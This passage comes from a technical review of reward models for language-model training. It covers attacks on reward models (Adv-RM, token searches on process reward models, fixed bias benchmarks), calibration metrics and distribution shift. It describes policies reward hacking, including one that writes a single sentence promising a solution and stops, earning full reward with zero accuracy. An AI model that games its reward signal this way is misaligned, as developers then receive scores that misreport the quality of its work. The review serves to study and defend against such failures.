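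The limit explains why gains stop but not why the gold reward falls. In the same simplified model, if a reward model always returned the expected gold reward given its training data, any policy's average score would equal its average gold reward. Optimisation could then never raise the score while lowering the gold reward. The fall must therefore come from reward models that give responses high scores without enough evidence in their training data.

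Less is known about generative reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that, across 16 configurations, larger policies and larger judges are both associated with higher peak quality. It cautions against treating this as a universal law because there are few configurations, the same learned evaluator both measured quality and selected which version of each policy to count, and the fits don't account for chance variation between training runs.

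### Training a policy to attack

Overoptimised policies are surprisingly poor at finding responses that a reward model scores too highly. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, but its responses met their strict criterion for a successful attack on only 1.3% of new prompts. The responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training a policy only to maximise its score doesn't push it towards bad responses if good ones also score well.

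Their own method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for finding bad responses. It uses the reward model under attack, with score $r_1$, and a second reward model, with score $r_2$, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$r_{\text{attack}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x) \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

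The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. Below the threshold, the attacker is trained only to raise the target's score, and the constant $C$ keeps its reward lower than any reward above the threshold. Above it, the attacker increases its reward mainly by lowering the second model's score, because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. The second model is a cheap substitute for a human who would notice that the response is bad. A filter keeps only responses for which the two models' scores differ by an unusually large amount.

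Every part of the method contributes to its success rate. In an experiment with a known gold reward, the full method met the strict criterion 93% of the time on the training prompts. The rate fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold, the attack never succeeded.

The same experiment compared Adv-RM with two older attacks designed for text classifiers:

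| Attack | Success on new prompts | Success by the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training carried too far | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The older attacks are designed to change a classifier's output while keeping a text's meaning, so the edited response is usually about as good as the original and its gold reward is unlikely to fall much. They also use far less computation. Training Adv-RM's attacker took about 12 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, whereas the older attacks involve no training. The comparison shows that the reward model was vulnerable, but not how the methods would compare with equal computation.

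Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. No exact gold reward exists for these, so they used the simpler criterion with three different judges:

| Reward model attacked | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
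| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper summarises these results as success rates above 80%, which is right for two of the three models if people are the judges. The human figures have standard errors of about 5 points for the 70B model and 6 for the 340B model, because the annotators judged only about 50 pairs for each method. The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. People judged the same attack on the 70B model a clear success, while Llama 405B judged it mostly a failure. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. But these judges can also overstate an attack's success. DeepSeek-R1 gave the synonym attack on the Skywork model a 56% success rate, compared with 20% according to people.

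Skywork's reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork's model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models did not transfer to each other.

### Retraining on successful attacks

Adv-RM also uses the attacks to repair the reward model. Each new preference pair has an above-average ordinary response as "chosen" and an attack response as "rejected". Adv-RM adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and attacks it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the trained policies worse, probably because the attack responses are too similar to each other. No human checks the labels, so if the attacker writes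 a good response, the new reward model learns to give it a low score.

The team then trained policies with the repaired reward models. With ordinary preference data and other models as judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model (the paper's introduction rounds this to three). An existing method that expands the training data with responses to unrelated prompts also did well, though training was less stable. With a known gold reward, the policy's peak score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards.

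Despite this large difference in training, the repaired reward model was only slightly more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 84.0% compared with 83.3% for the conventional one. Developers choosing between them by benchmark score would have had almost no reason to choose the repaired model, which took three times as much computation for the whole process, including training the policy.

### Fixed sets of known failures

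A search takes a lot of resources and has to be repeated for every reward model. The alternative is to collect known failures once and test every reward model on them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns. The flawed response may, for example, cite a false authority, leave out a necessary step of reasoning, answer a slightly different question, or hide a mistake behind polished writing.

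Of these pairs, 784 are about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are on average 1% longer than the good ones, so length is of little help in telling them apart. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's hard chat category, which has been available to developers since 2024.

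On 967 test pairs, eight reward models preferred the good response 67.5 to 84.1% of the time, but accuracy was much lower for some kinds of flaws. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B got every pair right when a flawed legal answer had one kind of broken reasoning, but only 21.4% when the flawed answer omitted caveats that the good one rightly included. That is 15 of 70 pairs, far fewer than the 35 expected from guessing. The model systematically rewards the removal of warranted caveats, and a policy trained on it would probably learn to give legal advice with unjustified confidence. Larger models were not always more accurate. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

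The gold reward for these pairs is more trustworthy than in most searches, because people with legal training checked them. The pairs also allow a fair comparison, since every model gets the same items. But a reward model can pass all 1,203 and still have a flaw outside the thirteen kinds they cover.

The same limit applies to repairs. HARVE takes pairs of responses in which a reward model preferred the flawed one, finds the directions in which the model's internal state differs between the flawed and good responses, and makes the score head ignore them. Fein and colleagues removed length bias in a similar way. HARVE raised scores on the targeted patterns by 15 to 36 points, depending on the model, and changed the average score on the other patterns by less than five points. A developer would still need to run a new search against the edited model to find out whether other attacks could succeed.

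### Attacks on process reward models

Process reward models score every step of a solution, which gives an attacker more scores to inflate. The gold reward is easier to obtain because mathematics problems have known answers.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) applied three fixed edits to 4,687 solutions. Before filtering, half the solutions in the dataset had been deliberately corrupted, for example by inserting an error. The edits added redundant steps, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly", and none was meant to change whether the solution was correct. The paper measured how often the score rose by more than 10% and how much the correlation between score and correctness fell.

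The arithmetic explains why redundant steps can help. If a developer averages the step scores, adding $m$ steps to a solution of $k$ steps changes the total by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{added}} - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the original average and $\bar r_{\text{added}}$ the average for the new steps. Eight steps that average 0.5 become a solution worth 0.7 if the policy adds eight restatements that each score 0.9. Taking the lowest step score instead would remove this incentive, unless the extra steps raised the scores of later ones.

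The weaknesses differed between models. Redundant steps raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, while reordering raised the scores of 32.8% under Math-Shepherd and reduced the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Scores can also become less informative without rising on average. Redundant steps slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score but also reduced the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.13.

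People checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that reordering had damaged 11.3% of the reordered ones. Some of the apparent weakness to reordering may therefore be a correct response to broken logic. Shihab and colleagues also note that their edits are simple and do not adapt to the reward model, so a search that does adapt might find more weaknesses.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used increasing amounts of search on three process reward models. Simple rewording changed the scores by less than 0.1. The team then used the models' internal gradients to look for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems:

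| Process reward model | Score before the search | Score with 100 added tokens | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | +0.62 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

The small Skywork model looks fragile in these results and Qwen's looks robust, but the averages come from only eight solutions to old problems and eight to new ones. The search was also supposed to raise the Qwen model's score, and it lowered it instead. That suggests that this particular search did not work on Qwen's model, but it is little evidence of whether another would.

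Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. With Qwen's model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while the policy's accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem and then stop. This scored highly because Qwen's model detects the first wrong step, and a solution without any mathematics has no wrong steps.

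With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems. This lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The original policy averaged 0.25, so the team attributes 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better mathematics, since the policy still got almost every training problem wrong.

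The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from a difficult mathematics competition, so it could hardly have earned its reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have improved at mathematics before it started exploiting the reward model, or might never have exploited it.

### Finding biases automatically

An adversarial search returns individual responses, and developers must then work out what those responses have in common. Some recent methods search for shared patterns directly. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method found both known and new biases. For example, Skywork-V2-8B often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. Few testers would have thought to include spacing in a fixed set of edits.

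*RewardExplainer* checks a proposed feature by adding it to one response and removing it from the other, then uses the results to train the model that proposes the features. For one reward model, 48% of the trained model's proposals moved both scores as predicted, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the trained model's proposals still failed the check, so developers should not trust an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

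The method used 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspicious patterns in the scores of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The model gave higher scores for padding, formal language, repetition of the user's details, unrequested topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. The last two can both make an answer look more credible without improving it, although they seem contradictory.

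The team then wrote these habits into rejected responses and fine-tuned three reward models on the results. They also fine-tuned copies on an equal amount of general preference data, which makes it possible to see how much the discovered biases contributed:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench before | After general data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
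| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of each improvement came from simply adding data. The targeted pairs added about 3 points on the two older models and 0.4 on the strongest one. Finding a bias automatically is useful to developers in any case, but these results are only modest evidence that it makes a reward model much more robust.

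### What a failed attack proves

A reward model may withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. The experiments above include clear cases of weak attacks. Against one reward model, synonym swaps never met the strict criterion, while Adv-RM succeeded on every new prompt. Qwen's process reward model withstood the token search but gave full marks to an empty promise. Reward models repaired with Adv-RM resist that attack, but a different one, such as a search through gibberish, might still succeed.

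Attack results are therefore lower bounds on vulnerability. A success proves that a weakness exists, but a reward model can have weaknesses even if every attack fails. Failures can still be informative if testers check that their attack can succeed. They can run it with the same budget against comparable reward models, or train a reward model with a deliberate flaw and see whether the attack finds it. They can also extend the search, because a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out reflects the size of the budget more than the robustness of the reward model.

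Random sampling allows a firmer conclusion about a specific policy. If testers draw 30,000 independent responses from the policy and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses are serious failures. This bound no longer applies once training changes the policy.

### Whether the failures would arise in training

One can also object that some of these attacks find responses no policy would ever write, and this is a serious objection when the responses are gibberish. Suppose a nonsense response has 2,048 tokens, each on average a hundredth as likely under the starting policy as a token in an ordinary answer. The whole response is then $10^{4096}$ times less likely. By the formula for the best penalised policy, a 26-point advantage raises its likelihood relative to the ordinary answer by a factor of only about $2 \times 10^{11}$ with $\beta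 = 1$. Even with $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $10^{1129}$, so the policy would still practically never write it.

Zhang and colleagues removed this obstacle in two ways. They did not penalize drift, and their scrambling step could turn the language model's ordinary text into nonsense. Their result proves that the reward model has very large errors, but not that normal training would reach them.

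The objection is much weaker against attacks that produce readable text. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy for reward on two reward models, with no attacker, and it found the flaws in both. Adv-RM gives indirect evidence too, because retraining on its attack responses allowed ordinary training to continue for longer. Ordinary training would therefore probably have exploited some of the weaknesses that Adv-RM found. No similar experiment exists for the gibberish attack, and Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on its results to future work.

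The gibberish attack is a practical threat if developers use a reward model to filter text that outsiders submit, and an outsider can query the model enough times to run the search. An outsider who wants to cheat can submit any text, however unlikely a policy would be to write it.

### What to report with an attack rate

A success rate on its own is therefore hard to interpret. The studies above differ in how much searching they did, what access the attacker had, who decided that a response was bad, and whether the attack worked beyond the cases used to develop it:

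| Test | Search | Access to the reward model | Gold reward | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A trained attacker, then four attempts per prompt in the test with known gold scores | Scores, plus a second reward model | A larger reward model, people or language models | To new prompts; weak or absent between reward models |
| Gibberish attack | A trained attacker, eight attempts per prompt | Scores | GPT-5's answer assumed better | To new prompts |
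| Token search on process reward models | 1,000 rounds, up to 100 tokens | Internal gradients | Solutions known to be flawed | To new problems, strongly for one model in three |
| EST-PRM | Three fixed edits | None needed to make the edits | Answer key and a human check | Effects differ between models |
| RewardHackBench | None | None needed to make the pairs | Lawyers and law students for most pairs | Same pairs for every model |

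Testers should also report how likely each successful response is under the policy that developers intend to train. None of the success rates above includes this likelihood, which would help distinguish urgent flaws from remote ones. Because attacks transferred poorly between reward models, developers can't rely on a published collection of another model's failures. They need to run the search on their own reward model and repeat it each time they retrain the model.

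## Calibration: whether score differences mean what they imply

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it implies match people's choices, so that responses with a one-point lead win about 73% of the time. Miscalibration is easy to overlook because a reward model can rank responses correctly and still imply the wrong probabilities.

### Four meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for at least four properties, and a reward model can have one without the others. The property just described is pairwise calibration.

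Best-of-several calibration applies to larger sets. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses, gives the probability that response $i$ is the best as

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

If a reward model scores four responses 3, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of being the best are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The model is calibrated if responses with a 64% probability are the best 64% of the time.

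Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that calibration on parts of a ranking does not in general imply calibration on its top places, or the reverse. One of their examples can be adapted to reward models. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them C > B > A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair splits people 50 to 50, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But equal scores also imply that each response is the favourite of a third of people, when B is the favourite of only a sixth.

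Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated reward" for something else, which is easier to follow as rank calibration. They replace a response's score with the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half:

$$C(x, y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a random response from that policy. In the medical example, A beats B, C and D and ties with itself, so its calibrated reward is about 0.875. This number is computed without human labels, so even a reward model that ranked everything backwards would produce calibrated rewards. It also differs from the share of people who would prefer A to a random response from the policy, which would be about 77% under the Bradley–Terry model. The calibrated reward is higher because it counts a narrow lead as a complete win.

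The fourth property, confidence calibration, concerns the confidence stated in a response. If a policy writes that it is 90% sure, a reward model should score that claim above a hedged one only when the answer is right. Gehrmann cites Leng and colleagues for the concern that reward models may score answers higher merely for sounding confident, and Fein and colleagues found a similar bias against hedging.

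Getting this order right is not enough to teach honest confidence. Suppose the policy states a probability $p$ that its answer is correct, and the reward is $+p$ if it is and $-p$ if it isn't. A policy with a 60% chance of being right earns $0.6p - 0.4p = 0.2p$ on average, so it does best by claiming certainty. A reward of

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, fixes this, because its average is highest when $p$ equals the true chance of being right. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses this kind of reward to train language-model judges to state the probability that people prefer a response. It also tries a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A judge that says 99% and is wrong loses 4.6 under the logarithmic reward but only about 1 under the squared one.

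Each use of a reward model needs a different property:

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N with one reward model | Correct order only |
| Choosing which preference pairs people should check | Pairwise calibration |
| Stating how likely the selected answer is to be the best of several | Best-of-several calibration |
| Reinforcement learning on many prompts | Score gaps on a similar scale for every prompt |
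| Adding the scores of several reward models | A common scale, such as rank calibration |
| Training a policy to state its confidence | Confidence calibration |
| One quality cut-off for all prompts | Scores that are comparable between prompts, which none of the four guarantees |

### Calculating calibration error

The most common measure of pairwise calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers group pairs by how confident the reward model is in the response it favours. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of pairs that the model gets right, then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

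$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in group $b$ and $n$ the total.

Take 100 pairs. A reward model is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. It is therefore overconfident by 10 points in the larger group and underconfident by 5 in the smaller one:

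$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

The ECE is 8% and the accuracy is 74%.

Halving every score difference doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays at 74%. But the 90% confidence drops to 75% and the 60% confidence to 55%, so the ECE becomes about 7%. Dividing the differences by 100, as in the shrunken model, would raise the ECE to about 24%, again without changing accuracy.

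Developers can often correct the scale without retraining. If $d$ is the lead of the higher-scoring response, Platt scaling replaces the implied probability $\sigma(d)$ with

$$\sigma(a d + b)$$

and chooses the constants $a$ and $b$ that best fit some labelled pairs. With $b$ fixed at zero, the best $a$ in the example is about 0.66, which lowers the ECE to about 4%. If $b$ can vary too, $a = 0.43$ and $b = 0.45$ match both groups exactly and the ECE falls to zero. However, two responses with equal scores would then each have a 61% chance of beating the other, which is impossible. Developers who need probabilities that add up should keep $b$ at zero and accept the remaining error.

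All these versions rank the pairs identically. The table also includes a model that gets the same 74 pairs right but is equally confident in every pair.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE, two groups | ECE, one group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.194 |
| Differences halved | 74% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.192 |
| Differences × 0.66 | 74% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.190 |
| Platt scaling with both constants | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0.187 |
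| 74% confidence in every pair | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0.192 |

The ECE depends on how testers group the pairs. If they put all 100 pairs in one group, the original model's overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel, and its ECE falls to 4%. The halved model's ECE stays at 7% because the model is underconfident about both kinds of pair. The halved model therefore looks worse than the original, although it looked better with two groups.

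Small groups create a different problem, because their accuracy varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident on 60 pairs usually wouldn't get exactly 54 right. If the example's model were perfectly calibrated, its ECE on 100 pairs would still average about 4%. With the 16,038 human votes in PPE divided into ten equal groups, chance would add only about 1%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so it doesn't require groups, and lower is better. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on process reward models, points out that the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, while ECE can give a perfect result to a model that always states the average. The model in the last row of the table does this. Its ECE is zero, but its probabilities don't help developers choose which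 pairs to double-check. Its Brier score is only slightly worse than the Platt-scaled model's, because most of the score comes from uncertainty that neither version can remove.

The order of the responses can also distort the result. If testers always list the chosen response first and ask for the probability that people prefer the first one, the first response is always the preferred one, so only a model that is always certain of this will look calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models, therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order with opposite labels.

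### What the labels leave out

The result of a calibration test also depends on how the dataset records disagreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. If one randomly chosen person labels each such pair, A will be the chosen response 70% of the time, and a calibrated reward model will imply 70%. But if the dataset keeps only the majority vote of three people, A will be chosen 78% of the time, and with eleven people, 92%. A reward model that correctly implied 70% would then look underconfident, while one that matched the majority labels would look perfectly calibrated despite overstating how much people agree. *Judging with Confidence* addresses this by training the judge on the average of several people's votes.

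On benchmarks with known right answers, such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, 70% confidence should mean that the reward model picks the correct answer 70% of the time, regardless of which answer people prefer. A reward model cannot always meet this standard and also be calibrated to human preferences. Suppose that for every question, 30% of people prefer the wrong answer. A model calibrated to those preferences would give the right answer a 70% probability each time. It would then pick the right answer every time, so it would be underconfident by 30 points on a correctness benchmark.

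A 50% probability is ambiguous as well. People may be evenly split, or the reward model may have been trained on too little relevant data to predict what they prefer. *RewardUQ* compares methods that separate these cases by giving each score a range, for example by training several versions of part of the model and measuring how much their scores differ. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each give or take 0.5, the implied preference for A is 73% but could be from 50% to 88%. Developers have used such ranges to filter out or penalise uncertain responses during policy training, and to decide which pairs people should label next. The model's size and starting point affected the results most. Most earlier work started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests it would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

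### Results on standard benchmarks

Some researchers had already studied calibration when Lambert and Calandra asked for tests of it. *RewardUQ* cites work from 2022 and 2023 that used ECE for preference probabilities. But that work did not lead to a standard test, and more recent studies measure such different things that their figures are hard to combine.

Thies and colleagues tested best-of-several calibration on the Bradley–Terry reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties category because it allows several correct answers. For every other prompt, each reward model assigned a probability to each of four responses, and the researchers pooled these probabilities into ten groups to calculate the ECE. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the two rankings did not match perfectly. They matched most closely for the overall leaderboard score. Among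 the categories, they matched more closely for safety and staying on topic than for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, so confidence can track it, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

Some of the correlation may be automatic. Consider a reward model that is always certain and picks the right response with probability $a$. A quarter of its stated probabilities are 1 and the rest are 0, and the ECE works out as

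$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-a) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

So a model that is 84% accurate has an ECE of 8%, and one that is 60% accurate has an ECE of 20%. If most reward models are very confident, their ECE will add little information beyond their accuracy.

The formula printed in the paper is also a problem, because it divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores without exponentiating them first. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would then give 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%. Adding 10 to each score, which makes no difference in a Bradley–Terry model, would change these to 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. This may be a slip in the notation, since the paper says elsewhere that models often output logarithms of the quantities that belong in the formula. If the calculations used the formula as printed, the results would depend on an arbitrary constant in the scores.

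Thies and colleagues also found a sign that giving each item a single score can cause miscalibration. They trained separate classifiers that were well calibrated at predicting people's choices within pairs of films or German political parties. When they converted the predictions into one score per item, calibration became poor. Standard reward models also have to fit every comparison with one score per response.

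Two papers from 2026 report low calibration errors for new kinds of reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations instead of preference pairs. A language model classified each reaction from the user's next message, and the team kept 186,000 responses in four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model's score is the expected level, between 1 and 4. To test calibration, they used RM-Bench pairs in which both responses have the same style. They fitted Platt scaling on half the pairs and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

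The comparison is hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled ArmoRM's scores in the same way. Platt scaling is designed to reduce calibration error, and they fitted it on the same kind of pairs they used for the test. Their result shows that score differences can be converted into reliable probabilities when labelled examples are available, but it doesn't show that the differences were calibrated beforehand.

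The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that it gets a higher rating. A further training method, region flooding tuning, uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to push ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the ECE for placing responses in these three tiers was 26.7% for the base language model, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% for the version with region flooding.

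That 5.2% cannot be compared with WildReward's 2.76%, because it is for predicting the quality tier of a single response, while WildReward's figure is for predicting the winner of a pair. The benchmarks also differ, and WildReward used Platt scaling. Region flooding had an advantage over the plain ordinal model too, because it trains on the same three tiers that the test uses. The paper does show that calibration can improve while accuracy falls. In the 32-billion-parameter model, region flooding halved the calibration error but reduced ordinary accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%.

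Balashankar and colleagues looked at individual prompts instead of averages. They took ten random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 responses to each from the starting policy, and plotted each response's score against its rank. By their definition, a calibrated model's points would lie on a straight line. For most prompts, the points were far from the line, and the distance varied between prompts.

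This is a small test of one reward model. A curved plot does not prove that the scores are wrong, because even the true rewards will not lie on a straight line if most answers to a prompt are mediocre and a few are excellent. The variation between prompts matters more, because it could mean that the same score difference represents a large improvement on one prompt and a small one on another.

An overall ECE can hide differences in calibration between subjects. Suppose a reward model is 80% confident about every pair in a test set split equally between mathematics and poetry, and it gets 95% of the mathematics pairs and 65% of the poetry pairs right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 15 points too low for mathematics and 15 points too high for poetry.

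### Whether calibration matters if only the order counts

Developers who only want the best response can reasonably ignore calibration if they use best-of-N with a single reward model.

In reinforcement learning, adjusting the weight $\beta$ of the penalty for drift can correct a scale error that is the same for every prompt, but not one that varies between prompts. Suppose the four ordinary responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0 on one prompt, and equally good responses to another prompt score 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best penalised policy gives the top response a share of 64% on the first prompt and 29% on the second. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the second share to 64%, but the policy then almost always produces the top response on the first prompt.

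Rank calibration removes these differences in scale. It also limits the damage from a response with an undeservedly high score. The blind-spot model scores E at 9 and A at 3, but rank calibration changes these scores to just under 1 and about 0.87. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best penalised policy then writes A 91% of the time and E only 1.3%, for an average true reward of 2.8. With the raw scores, no choice of $\beta$ raises the average true reward above about 1.9. However, if $\beta$ were as low as 0.01, the policy would still mostly write E even after rank calibration.

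Rank calibration discards the size of the gaps between scores. If four answers are worth 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00, it spreads them as widely as answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, so training will optimize the policy for differences that hardly matter. The ranks are also estimates. Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 responses for each prompt, which by their formula puts every calibrated reward for a prompt within 0.14 of its true value with 95% confidence. The calibration step took about 29% of total training time.

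Their experiments suggest that it can be worth the effort. Policies trained on calibrated rewards won more comparisons for the same amount of drift on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and did about as well as the best existing methods on summarisation. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels 76 to 78% of the time, so people might have seen smaller gains or none. GRPO, a training algorithm that also compares each response with others to the same prompt, performed similarly, so developers who use it may already get much of the benefit.

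Balashankar and colleagues also tested whether calibration makes a reward model rely less on superficial clues. They added "Sure" to the start of every preferred response in the helpfulness training data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. In the test data, they added the phrases to the worse responses instead, so a reward model that relied on these phrases would score the worse responses higher. The calibrated models remained more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

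This experiment is weak evidence that calibration itself reduces reliance on planted phrases, so it answers the objection less well than it first appears to. Accuracy depends only on order, and the paper proves that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores the response with the planted phrase higher, its calibrated version cannot score it lower. Calibration can create a tie when no sampled response scores between the two. If testers count a tie as half right, ties would raise the accuracy of a model that had misranked more than half the pairs because of the phrases. Differences in training between the two versions could also explain the gain, and the paper discusses neither possibility.

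The objection has a better answer when developers combine reward models. Suppose one model scores helpfulness from 0 to 10 and another scores safety from 0 to 1. Response A gets 8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while B gets 6 and 0.9. The totals are 8.1 and 6.9, so best-of-N picks A, and the safety model has almost no influence. This can happen even if each model ranks every response perfectly on its own. If the scores are spread evenly over their ranges, rank calibration changes the totals to 0.9 and 1.5, and B wins. Balashankar and colleagues note that weighted sums are known to let a policy exploit whichever reward dominates.

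Calibration also affects how much human checking developers pay for. In the example with 100 pairs, a developer who sends every pair below 70% confidence to a person would send 40. If the score differences were a third as large, the 90% confidence would fall to 68% and all 100 pairs would go to a person, although the reward model would be just as accurate. Filtering by score difference doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as larger differences tend to mean fewer mistakes. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs in which WildReward's scores differed by at least 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on them was 87%, up from just under 80% for all pairs. But developers need calibration to know in advance how accurate the remaining pairs will be.

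A single cut-off for all prompts requires more than pairwise calibration, which doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Rank calibration only compares a response with others to the same prompt, so a cut-off of 0.85 keeps roughly the top 15% of answers even if all of them are bad. Balashankar and colleagues used such a cut-off to decide when a policy should stop generating new attempts. This is reasonable if the aim is to beat the policy's usual answers, but the cut-off would not work as a minimum standard for safety.

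Peng and colleagues directly tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 responses that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received response scored higher than a badly received one, even when the two answered different prompts. WildReward did much better than conventional reward models. However, WildReward had an advantage because its training labels came from nearly the same automated reading of users' reactions as the test labels. A fairer test would use ratings from people who judged each response on a fixed scale.

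## How accuracy and calibration change under distribution shift

Testers measure a reward model's accuracy and calibration on particular prompts and responses, with labels from particular people. Once the model is in use, the prompts, the responses and the people judging them can all change, and the original results may no longer hold.

### Four kinds of shift

Prompts can shift, as when a reward model trained on requests for summaries judges answers to legal questions. Even if the prompts stay the same, responses can shift because a newer language model writes the responses or they are in another language.

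A change of labellers can change which response is preferred, even when the prompts and responses stay the same. Suppose 73% of the original labellers prefer A to B, but only 40% of a new group do. A reward model calibrated to the first group overstates A's support in the second by 33 percentage points and picks the less popular response. Methods that examine only prompts and responses cannot detect this kind of shift.

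The policy itself causes another shift as it trains against the reward model. This one is the hardest to handle because it moves towards the reward model's mistakes. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\delta(y)$ the amount by which the reward model overrates response $y$. By the formula for the best penalised policy,

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\; e^{\delta(y)/\beta}$$

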